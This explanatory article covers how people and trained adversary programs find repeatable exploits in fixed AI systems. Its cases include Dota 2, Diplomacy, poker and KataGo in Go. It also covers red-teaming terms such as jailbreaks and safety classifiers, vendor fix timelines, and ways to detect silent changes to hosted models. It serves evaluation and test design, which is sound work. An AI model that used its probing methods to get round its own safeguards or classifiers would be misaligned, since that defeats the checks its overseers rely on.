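# How people find and exploit weaknesses in fixed AI systems, and how long vendors take to fix them

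## What a fixed system is, and why repeated probing changes the test

A fixed system is an AI system whose weights, settings and filters stay the same while people probe it. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the system responds to an input. A chess engine is fixed between versions, and a language model that a company offers over the internet is roughly fixed between updates. Claims that a system is superhuman, or that its safeguards hold, usually rest on tests of a fixed system, but the people who later use or attack it have far more time with it than the testers had. Evidence on how people find weaknesses, and how quickly vendors fix them, comes from long contests between people and game-playing programs and from human testing of language models.

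A fixed system can still respond to what happens during a conversation or match. A language model's answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation, and some game programs adapt to an opponent during a match. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) describes programs from two competitions of the early 2000s that could consult every earlier move of the current 1,000-round match but had no information that identified the opponent. Such a program can play quite cleverly within a match, but it starts every match in the same state.

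Someone who loses to a fixed system on Monday can work out why, try something else on Tuesday, and tell a friend what worked, while the system stays the same. In game theory terms, fixing one player's strategy turns a two-player game into a problem for a single learner, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*. The opponent becomes part of the environment, like the walls of a maze, and trial and error can find a way through. The learner looks for a blind spot, meaning a kind of situation in which a generally strong system fails predictably. An exploit is a repeatable way of causing that failure on purpose. Members of the public found exploits in a program for the video game Dota 2, and people have learned one that beats leading Go programs.

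### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Average-case performance is how well a system does against the opponents or inputs it usually meets. Worst-case performance is how well it does against the opponent or input it handles worst. The two can rank systems differently. When Lanctot and colleagues played 43 of the old competition programs against one another, Phasenbott won 232 points a match on average and Shofar won 152. But the most damaging opponent in the field took 112 points a match from Phasenbott and only 17 from Shofar. Phasenbott is the better choice for a tournament against the usual field, and Shofar is probably better against opponents who have time to study it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scoring agents against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle agents that happen to exploit those opponents'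 quirks.

Exploitability puts a number on the worst case. The definition here is for two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Every such game (if it is finite) has a value, which is the average result when both sides play as well as possible. For a fixed strategy *s*,

exploitability of *s* = max over *t* of *u*(*t*, *s*) − *v*

where *u*(*t*, *s*) is what an opponent using strategy *t* wins on average against *s*, and *v* is the value of the game to that opponent. In words, it is the most that any opponent can win against the fixed strategy, minus the value of the game. The strategy *t* that reaches the maximum is a best response. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) has the same quantity seen from the other chair, as the value of the game less the fixed player's worst-case payoff. Some papers, including that of Timbers and colleagues, average the figure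 over both players' strategies, so numbers from different papers are not always comparable.

Rock-paper-scissors is a convenient example because its value is zero. Suppose a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and a program plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, choosing independently each round.

| Opponent's play | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
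| Always paper | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.10 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.10 |
| Random, a third each | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

No mixture of the three moves does better than the best single one, so the program's exploitability is 0.10 a round. Choosing moves at random is the optimal strategy in this game, in the sense that nobody can beat it, but it only breaks even against this program.

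The weakness is also hard to see in the results. For the player who always chooses paper, the variance of a single round is 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.10² = 0.69, so the standard deviation is about 0.83. In a match of 25 rounds, the expected lead is 2.5 points with a standard deviation of about 4.2, and the paper player fails to finish ahead roughly three times in ten. Over *n* rounds, the average score per round has a standard error of 0.83/√*n*. The expected average of 0.10 equals two standard errors when *n* = 4 × 0.69 / 0.01 = 276. Even then, the observed lead exceeds two standard errors only about half the time. It takes about 560 rounds for that to happen four times in five.

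Larger biases take far fewer rounds to detect, because the number of rounds needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the edge. One of the simplest programs in the competition field plays 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. Always playing rock earns an average of 0.40 a round against it, so by the same arithmetic the bias takes 16 rounds to detect.

The paper player described so far knew what to do from the start. A real prober doesn't, but can find out by playing at random, which loses nothing on average, and counting the program's moves. After a little over 200 rounds, rock's share is about two standard errors above one third, and the prober can switch to paper for good. This works only because the program never responds. An opponent who was also counting could switch to scissors and win every round after that, so always playing paper is far more exploitable than the program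 it beats.

A champion who plays safe may therefore leave most of a system's weakness unexploited. Timbers and colleagues tested this in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game that researchers use, by matching a nearly optimal strategy against a poorly trained learning agent. The nearly optimal strategy won comfortably but gained only about 30% of what the best possible opponent could have, so its margin of victory was a poor measure of how bad the agent was.

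In small games a computer can find the best response exactly. In large ones nobody can. No-limit hold'em poker for two players, for example, has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. For large games, people instead measure the best exploit found so far, which is only a lower bound on how exploitable the system is and depends on who searched and for how long. In the rock-paper-scissors field, the most damaging of the existing programs won on average about 75% as much as the new opponents that Lanctot and colleagues later trained against each target. A search can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the target. When Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against successive versions of a chess program, it beat an early version and none of the later ones. They suspected that the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against the later versions.

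Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find, a limitation that matters more for the rest of the subject. A strong chess player with one obscure losing line and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, since the best opponent beats both every time, but the first is clearly the better player. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also assessing how hard the exploit is to learn, for instance by measuring how much training it takes. For human probers, the natural counterpart is discovery time, the time or effort between getting access to a system and finding the first working exploit.

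### Non-transitivity

A program that beats the champion can still lose to players the champion beats, because strength in many games is non-transitive. This means that A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example.

More complex games also contain such cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proves that a large class of games, including Go, chess, Dota 2 and StarCraft, contains very long ones. The title describes the shape of a game's strategies when height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling, which is greatest at middle levels of skill. The strategies in the long cycles are weak by ordinary standards, though better than deliberately losing, and people trying to win would rarely play them. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts the three-step cycles that pass through each strategy in records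 of online games from 2019 and 2020, and finds the same shape.

This means that a rating, which reduces strength to one number, can't rule out that a top program loses to some odd, mediocre-looking strategy. It doesn't prove that any particular top program does, and most of the cycling happens well below the top. Ordinary opponents are unlikely to find such a strategy by chance, so someone has to search for it.

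### Terms for testing language models

Exploitability in the exact sense does not apply to a language model, because there is no game value to subtract, but the distinction between average and worst case still applies. A model may refuse nearly every harmful request from ordinary users and still fail against one person who has spent a week probing it.

Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets a prohibited output past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests, which makes it much more serious than one that works for a single question. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. When a classifier is in place, testers are probing both it and the main model, and either may be responsible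 when an attempt fails.

A result also depends on what the testers knew and were allowed to do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An hour of testing by someone with inside information about a filter provides different evidence from an hour of testing by an outsider.

### Five dates

Five dates describe the history of a weakness, and most disagreements about how quickly a vendor responded are about which two dates to measure between.

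| Date | What happens | Interval since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Users get access to the system | – |
| First exploit | Someone produces the failure repeatably | Discovery time |
| Report | The vendor learns of the failure | Reporting delay |
| Fix deployed | A working fix reaches users | Remediation lag |
| Fix confirmed | A retest fails to break the repaired system | Confirmation delay |

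A retest is a new attempt to break the repaired system by testers who know about the repair. If they succeed, the vendor has not yet deployed a working fix, and the remediation lag is still running even if the vendor has announced one. For invited testers with early access, discovery time starts when they get access and may end before release. "First exploit" can only mean the first disclosed exploit, because a person who intends to use one has good reason to keep it secret. The period in which others could have used the weakness runs from the first exploit to the fix (or from release, if the exploit came earlier), so a vendor with a short remediation lag may still have left users exposed for months.

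Public records seldom contain all five dates. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. This was an ordinary defect rather than an exploit, but the gaps in the entry are typical. It gives the dates of the release and the fix but not the date OpenAI learned of the problem, so the remediation lag is unknown. Three days is an upper limit only if the company didn't know about the bug before release.

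### Checking that the system is still fixed

The same episode raises a problem for anyone testing a model on a company's servers, because the two models kept their names after the repair. A tester who began on September 24 and finished on September 26 would have tested two different systems under one name. OpenAI advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. Other names are designed to refer to different models over time, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. The company updated it in August, October and November 2026.

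Version numbers only partly show whether a system has stayed fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that the weights behind a given model ID will not change, but that the surrounding infrastructure can, including the request router, the sampling logic and the safety classifiers. This matters for someone testing safeguards, because the classifier may be what they are testing. If a jailbreak worked in the first week and failed in the second, a new filter may have blocked it while the model's weights stayed the same.

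In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to measure from outside how often hosted models change. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when a model hasn't changed, so the researchers looked for jumps well outside an endpoint's normal range. In a little over four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record of changes to check these against, and two providers they asked declined to give details.

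A later method needs only the visible output. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for short inputs for which two possible first words of the output are almost equally likely, because even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. Over 23 days they saw lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these is confirmed in the provider's changelog, which shows that requests for a Mistral model had been redirected to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about half a dollar per endpoint per year, which makes them affordable for many models.

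These checks can miss changes to safeguards, because a harmless prompt like the letter "x" is unlikely to reveal a new classifier that acts only on dangerous requests. Some models also lack the controls the methods need. OpenAI doesn't let users of GPT-6 Astra set the sampling temperature, which governs how random the output is, or see the probabilities, so neither method runs on it as designed. Testers can still log the model ID and time of every attempt, and resend at intervals a few prompts whose outcomes they already know, including some that the safeguards blocked. Better still, they can ask the vendor to commit in writing to freezing the model and its filters during the test.

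## Letting people play the same opponent many times

People have long tried to beat AI systems at games, but many of the famous matches were short, and in several the program changed during the match. How much a contest reveals about a program's weaknesses depends on the number of games, the skill of the players, whether they share what they find, what they stand to gain, and whether anyone repairs the program between sessions.

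In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat OG, the world champion team, in two straight games. An interviewer then asked N0tail, one of OG's players, whether the team could win at least one of five more games played right away. He was sure they could, and thought they would start winning more with ten games and win "very very reliably" with fifty. Alex Irpan, who reported the exchange on his blog, expected that once the public could play against the program, somebody would find a simple trick it couldn't handle.

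### A few games against an unfamiliar program

Short matches mostly measure how well people play against an unfamiliar opponent. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each in matches broadcast in January 2019. DeepMind used a different agent in each of the ten games, so a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might not have existed in the next. MaNa then beat an eleventh agent in a live game. This agent had to choose which part of the map to look at, as a human player does, while the earlier ones had an overhead view. According to Engadget's *DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros* (2019), MaNa exploited some of the agent's shortcomings.

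The agent's narrower view, its short training and MaNa's practice could each explain his win, and one game isn't enough to separate these explanations. Packt Hub reported that the new agent had trained for only seven days and that DeepMind had not tried it against a professional beforehand, although its internal rating was almost as high as the earlier version's. By then MaNa also had five games' experience of AlphaStar's general style. The overall score of 10–1 comes from eleven different agents, each of which played one game.

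A short contest can still expose a weakness if somebody tries the right thing. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, trained a neural network to play a fighting game in which players knock each other off a stage. The network practised for two weeks against old copies of itself and then played opponents at two major tournaments. It finished ahead of all ten ranked players whose results the paper lists, with 65 knockouts to their 36. But one player discovered that if they crouched at the edge of the stage, the network did not attack and eventually fell off the other side.

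No one could infer this weakness from the score of 65–36. The researchers hypothesize that the old copies never crouched at the edge, so the network had no experience of an opponent who did. The network also reacted within 33 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 for people, which probably helped in ordinary fighting but was no use against someone who wouldn't fight. In the researchers' earlier experiments, some agents that trained against the game's built-in opponent had learned a similar trick. They stood near the edge and took one hit, after which the opponent's follow-up attack missed and carried it off the stage.

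To play more than one character, Firoiu and colleagues later trained a separate network for each of six characters and had the networks practise against one another. These networks did not show the odd behaviour, and networks the team trained afterwards found no comparable trick, so the team "tentatively" declared the problem resolved. I would be more convinced if the player who found the original exploit had tried again.

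### Playing to win and playing to break the program

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend their bases. Each player controls a powerful character called a hero, while small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base. Some tournaments also include a one-against-one version, and in 2017 OpenAI built a bot for it that learned mainly by playing against itself. The table gives the bot's results against professionals during one week that August, as reported in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017). For comparison, 99.99% of Dota 2 players have a rating below 7,500.

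| Date | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Bot's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Blitz (former professional) | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| August 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| August 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| August 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| August 10 | Sumail | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| August 10 | Sumail, against the August 9 version | 8,300 | 1–2 |
| August 11 | Dendi | 7,300 | 2–0 |

The bot won 26 of 27 games, not counting three that Sumail played against the previous day's version. Several of the other players had expected him to work out how to beat the bot, but he called it unbeatable. He did, however, win two of his three games against the older version. Three games are very few, but they suggest that daily updates may have mattered a good deal to the bot's record.

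OpenAI also fixed a known weakness during the week. Pajkatt had won his game by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early and luring the bot into a fight. The bot usually judged correctly who would win a fight, but it had never met an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added this purchase to the options available in training. Two days later the team noticed that its newest version lost a lot of health at the start of each game, so they used Monday's version for the opening and the new one for the rest. They finished combining the two twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

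At The International, the annual championship held that week, OpenAI also let attendees play the bot. They played over 1,000 games and tried to win by any means they could think of. Three kinds of exploit worked:

- **Pulling creeps.** The player repeatedly drew the bot's creeps away as soon as they appeared, until dozens of them were chasing the player around the map. Without its creeps, the bot eventually lost its tower.
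- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, made the player much faster than the bot at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, and the player then had to use the head start to get another.
- **Early razes.** A raze is a blast that the hero can fire at a set distance. Several players killed the bot at the very start by landing three to five of them in a short time.

Only the razes took much skill, and the players who managed them had ratings of 6,000 to 7,000, lower than all but one of the professionals in the table. Pulling creeps would be strange against a human opponent, who would probably notice and respond. A professional who wants to show that he is the better player has little reason to try it, unlike someone who just wants to break the bot.

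The attendees' results are hard to compare with the professionals' because the attendees played far more games and, according to Irpan, faced an older version of the bot. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 1,000 games people won, so the exploits' success rates are unknown. OpenAI thought it could fix all three exploits in the same way as the magic wand problem. It added that the five-a-side game would need a system able to handle "totally weird and wacky situations" it had never seen.

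### Thousands of teams with two games each

By the time OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI knew that its earlier one-against-one bot had been exploitable but didn't know whether the new program was. It therefore announced the Arena, where anyone could play OpenAI Five online for about 78 hours, from the evening of April 18 to the end of April 21 (OpenAI, 2019). The program did not learn during the event (WIN.gg, *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*), so everyone faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked.

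*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them (99.4%) and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams.

Of OpenAI Five's wins, 3,140 came from people abandoning the game, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Without these games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Excluding them hardly changes the win rate but greatly reduces the amount of testing, because people abandoned more than two-fifths of all games. They had little reason to finish a losing game when only a place on a public leaderboard was at stake. An abandoned game can still be a useful test, since a team can try an idea for the opening, see whether it works, and leave to try another.

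The first human win came after 459 games, or six hours and nine minutes, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. WIN.gg reports that only three teams had won by the end of the first 1,000 games. If the 29 winning teams had appeared at a steady rate, there would have been four by then. So these figures show little sign that players became much more successful as knowledge spread over the weekend.

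Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the Dota community had teamed up to catalogue every weakness, and that nobody had found the sort of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. His claim seems right for tricks that an ordinary team could learn in a weekend. The players who won were mostly very good, with an average rating of 6,500.

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reported that one team won ten games, nearly a quarter of all the program's losses. The other 28 winning teams had 32 wins between them, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. (Engadget also mentions three other teams with three wins in a row, but the 29 winning teams would then have at least 44 wins in total, not 42.) The team with ten wins seems to have found a repeatable way to beat the program, but Engadget and GamesBeat don't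 report how many games it lost. Ten wins in twelve attempts would be much stronger evidence of a repeatable method than ten in a hundred.

N0tail's prediction was about a top team playing fifty games, but the average Arena team played 2.3, so the event hardly tested it. The same total number of games could have given 145 teams fifty each. That would have been a better test of whether strong players can learn to beat the program, but a worse test of whether the general public can find a trick by chance. The rules also removed some places where the program might have had a blind spot, because players could choose from only 17 of 117 heroes and couldn't use items that let them control several units at once. OpenAI retired the program from competition after the event, so N0tail never got to play fifty games against it.

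### Experts who set out to find weaknesses

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each command a European power and try to capture supply centres. In the version without negotiation, players communicate only through their moves. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a program for this version called SearchBot. It starts from a neural network, called the blueprint, that imitates human players. On each turn, SearchBot looks for a move that holds up well against the other players' likely moves, assuming that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards.

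SearchBot first played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website. Its average score was 26.6%, compared with one seventh (14.3%) for an average player, and it ranked 17th of 901 players. Anonymous play measures average-case performance well because opponents treat the program like anyone else, but it also prevents them from studying the program. Gray and colleagues noted that players might adapt to a program they met often, and designed a separate test for this.

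Gray and colleagues invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. In each game, one of them played against six identical copies of a program. Moore and Fried played 35 games against each of three programs: DipNet, an earlier program from other researchers, then the blueprint alone, then SearchBot. A score above 14.3% means the human was winning on average. Gray and colleagues also trained programs to exploit two of their own systems.

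| Target | Experts' score | Trained exploiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% | – |
| Blueprint | 22.5% | at least 54% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% | – |
| Weaker, faster imitation of SearchBot | – | at least 42% |

The experts' failure against SearchBot, the strongest program, is more striking because they played it last, when they had the most practice. For each of the seven powers, they played five games against DipNet, five against the blueprint and then five against SearchBot. SearchBot also builds on the blueprint, which they had just learned to beat.

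The sample of 35 expert games is small, as the paper acknowledges. In the website games, the standard error was 3.2 percentage points over 116 games. If scores varied as much in the experts' games, their standard error would be nearly six points. The drop from 39.1% to 5.7% is much too large to be chance, but the gap between 5.7% and the break-even score of 14.3% would be only about one and a half standard errors. Scores near zero probably vary less, which would make the evidence stronger.

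The abstract describes SearchBot as "unexploitable by expert humans", but two experts and 35 games are not enough to support that claim. The experts scored 22.5% against the blueprint, while a program trained to exploit it scored at least 54%, so the experts had missed most of its weakness. Training such a program against SearchBot itself was impractical because SearchBot took at least a minute per turn. Gray and colleagues argue that SearchBot is almost certainly much less exploitable than the imitation they attacked instead. That is plausible, but they could not check it with their most powerful test.

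*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong players can adapt to its best Pokémon agent and beat it "after enough successive games". The agent was trained for competitive battles, in which each player brings a team of creatures and both sides choose their moves at the same time. Using the same team every time, it won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But the players reported that it performed worse in certain situations.

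The paper doesn't report how many games it took to discover the weakness. Listing the results in order of play would have helped. The agent's two wins in five matches could mean that it was slightly weaker than the advanced player all along, or that it won the first two and then lost three because the player had worked out how to beat it.

The evidence from machine tests is clearer. Angliss and colleagues trained an exploiter against each of four agents, and after three million training steps it won nearly every game. Three of their agents also beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The first beat the second by 83 games to 17, the second beat the third by the same score, and the third beat the first by 62 to 38. A strong player with time to experiment may be able to learn the style that beats a given agent.

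### Repairing the program between sessions

The longest contests were in poker, which also has the clearest case of a program that changed while people were studying it. In no-limit Texas hold'em, a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. This creates far too many possibilities for a computer to work through, so programmers have often solved a simplified game, or abstraction, with only a few bet sizes. If the simplified game includes bets of 1,000 and 2,000 chips and an opponent bets 1,300, the program may treat the bet as 1,000 and respond to the wrong amount. An opponent who notices can choose the bet sizes that make the program lose the most chips through this error.

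Claudico was a program of this type. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, Ganzfried (2015) recounts Claudico's match against four leading specialists in Pittsburgh, from April 24 to May 8, 2015. Each specialist played 20,000 hands. To reduce the role of luck, the organisers put the players in pairs and dealt each pair the same hands with the cards reversed. If Doug Polk received two aces against Claudico, Claudico received the same aces against his partner, Jason Les.

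The professionals beat Claudico by just over 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is a compulsory bet used as the unit of stakes). *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that this margin was only borderline statistically significant, even after 80,000 hands. The same work shows that a program's losses to humans may be far smaller than its worst-case losses. A simple search program called local best response played Hyperborean, a strong program from 2014 that also relied on a simplified game. It won 721 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it could only fold or call, and 4,675 when it could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds. Folding every hand would lose 750. Hyperborean and Claudico were different programs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the professionals probably left most of Claudico's weakness unexploited.

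In January 2017 a successor, Libratus, played four professionals for 20 days and 120,000 hands. It won $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. This is about 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and The Gradient's *Libratus* puts the statistical significance at 99.98%. The result was clearer than its predecessor's mostly because the margin was larger, since playing 50% more hands reduces the noise by less than a fifth.

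Libratus also repaired itself overnight. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe its design, in which the repairs worked roughly like this:

1. Before the match, a supercomputer solved a simplified version of the game. The solution, again called a blueprint, was detailed for the early betting rounds and only approximate for the later ones.
2. When a hand reached the later rounds, Libratus built a more detailed model of the rest of the hand and solved it on the spot. Unusual bets did little harm there.
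3. In the early rounds, Libratus mostly relied on the blueprint and rounded an unfamiliar bet to a nearby size. This left gaps that the professionals could exploit.
4. After each day's play, an algorithm examined the bets that the professionals had made and ranked the missing sizes. It gave priority to sizes that they used often and that were far from any size in the blueprint.
5. Overnight, the supercomputer calculated responses to the few sizes at the top of the list and added them to the blueprint.
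6. The next day, the professionals faced a program in which those gaps no longer existed.

The algorithm used the professionals' bets only to decide where to improve the blueprint. It didn't model the professionals or exploit their habits, so the repairs should also have helped against other opponents.

This was a clever way to build a strong poker player, but it makes the match a poor test of a fixed system. A professional who found a profitable bet size one day might lose the advantage the next, and the more he used it, the more likely the algorithm was to repair it. An exploit that took three days to develop might never work. The final margin is an average over about 20 versions of the program, each played for no more than a day.

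Libratus might well have won even without repairs during the match. According to The Gradient, its superiority was clear after a few days, when it had received few repairs. The match can't show whether the professionals would have caught up if they had played the first day's version for all 20 days. The result applies to a program backed by a supercomputer, with weaknesses repaired in less than a day. Someone who received only a copy of the program would not get the same protection.

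The organisers could have frozen the program for one pair of professionals and updated it for the other, but this comparison could have detected only a large effect. The reported significance implies a standard error of about 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand for the full match. With half the hands in each group, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of about 80. To show up clearly, the repairs would have had to improve the program's results by around 160 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is more than Libratus's winning margin.

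### Choosing a design

How much one person or team has played against one version of a system is a better measure of how thoroughly people have tested it for exploits than the total number of games, which can be misleading.

| Contest | Play against a single version |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | 1 game per player |
| OpenAI Five against OG | 2 games |
| OpenAI Five Arena | 2.3 games per team on average |
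| Dota 2 bot against professionals, 2017 | 2 to 10 games per player |
| SearchBot against experts | 35 games between two players |
| Libratus | about 1,500 hands per player |

Libratus's margin of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand is small compared with the luck in a single hand, so a player can't tell from one day's results whether a new idea is working. The player has to reason about why the idea should work, or look at the program's responses instead of the winnings.

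A test of whether people can learn to beat a system should probably give a moderate number of strong players dozens of games each and keep the system frozen throughout. A large public event is a useful addition, because amateurs may try things that experts consider silly. The 2017 Dota bot did much better against experts than against the crowd. But people who play only twice can't replace players who have time to follow up an idea.

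The professionals who played Libratus split $200,000 according to their results. This gave them a reason to take the match seriously, but it also made experiments costly, because a player who spent a day losing to map the program's responses would earn less, even though he was helping the test. If the aim is to find exploits, it seems better to pay for each demonstrated exploit, add a bonus if another player can repeat it, and not penalise players for games they lose along the way.

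It is harder to decide whether players should share their findings. Sharing makes it more likely that someone will turn a promising idea into a working exploit, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because ten successful teams may all have copied one discovery. One solution is to keep the teams apart for the first half of the contest, record when each first succeeds, and let them share notes in the second half.

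If the system is fast enough, organisers should also train a program to exploit it while people play. In Diplomacy and Pokémon, programs trained to exploit the system found more than people did in the published results. People may then be able to learn the exploit by studying the program's games, as they did in Go.

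## Finding a blind spot by machine and teaching it to a person: the case of Go

Professionals and amateurs have played against the Go program KataGo and used it to analyse their games since David Wu published it in 2019. They had far more time with it than people had with the programs in any of the matches described so far. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) a reliable way to beat KataGo that, as far as they know, nobody had used before. They found it by training another program to look for weaknesses. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, then learned the method from that program's games and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

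In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and takes its stones off the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties, so the move is illegal or pointless. A group that can't make two eyes or connect to a living group is usually dead, although its stones stay on the board until the opponent captures them. If two such groups surround each other, they are in a race, and the first to run out of liberties is captured. The game ends when both players pass,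 and the player who controls more of the board wins.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. The network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. The search then explores how the game might continue. Its effort is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human from about 128 visits. At 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

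KataGo learned by playing against itself, which offers little protection against strategies it would never try. In principle, self-play should remove the easy weaknesses, because a copy that finds one by chance will win with it, and training will then teach KataGo to defend against it.

Timbers and colleagues had already trained an attacker to play Go against a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. The attacker won 90% of its games when the replica did no searching and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. The replica was proprietary and had never played a human, so Wang and colleagues had to estimate its strength from indirect comparisons, which placed it somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly better than the best. KataGo was a better target because anyone could download it and its strength was well established.

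Wang and colleagues call their attacking program an adversary. They trained it as follows:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo. They could run its network on any position, but the attack made no use of the weights themselves.
2. They gave the adversary a much smaller network, which needs about one-fiftieth of the computing per position, and started it from random weights. Starting from KataGo's weights would have required access that they had ruled out, and might simply have produced a slightly better Go player.
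3. The adversary played only against the frozen KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
4. Whenever the adversary's search reached a position where it was KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's own network to predict the reply. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent thinks as the searcher does, so it would miss mistakes that only KataGo makes.
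5. The adversary first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, which are public. It moved on to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games (or three-quarters, later in training). After it could beat the strongest network without search, KataGo's search budget rose in stages to 131,072 visits.

The last step is included because an adversary that starts with random weights would lose almost every game against the latest KataGo and have little to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suspected that their chess attacker had this problem. Against a beginner-level version of KataGo, the adversary wins some games and can learn from them.

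In the fourth step, the adversary predicts what KataGo's network would play without search, although the real KataGo may search thousands of positions and choose a different move. Simulating the full search would be more accurate, but it would multiply the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

A high win rate could mean that the adversary had found an exploit or that it had just become better at Go. To tell which, Wang and colleagues also tracked how much computing it used and checked whether weak players could beat it. If the adversary beats KataGo but loses to people whom KataGo beats, the results are non-transitive and the adversary must be exploiting a specific weakness.

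### An attack that depended on passing

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to stop playing too early. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer programs often use Tromp-Taylor rules, which count the board as it stands. An enemy stone that nobody has bothered to capture can then spoil a whole area of territory. (The version in these tests removes enemy stones only from areas that are completely safe.)

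The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones, which a human would have called dead, across KataGo's side of the board. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won because KataGo got no points for the territory that contained those stones. Without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games this way. In a sample of 250 games, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average when it was one move away from losing by 86.

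Wang and colleagues answer the objection that KataGo played like a sensible person and lost on a technicality. They point out that it had trained under these rules and that they had switched off the features that make it pass in a more human way. But the weakness was shallow. When KataGo used just 8 visits, the adversary's standard version won only 15% of games, and at 32 visits it could no longer exploit KataGo at all.

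The team repaired the weakness by hand, with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the game could still change. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version. But the repair created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is often to pass, which the repaired KataGo wasn't allowed to do. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the repaired program, though it lost to the original.

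### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against a version of KataGo with the passing weakness repaired. The new adversary found a different exploit, the cyclic attack, which doesn't depend on passing or on how the players count the score. It captures a large group that KataGo could have saved.

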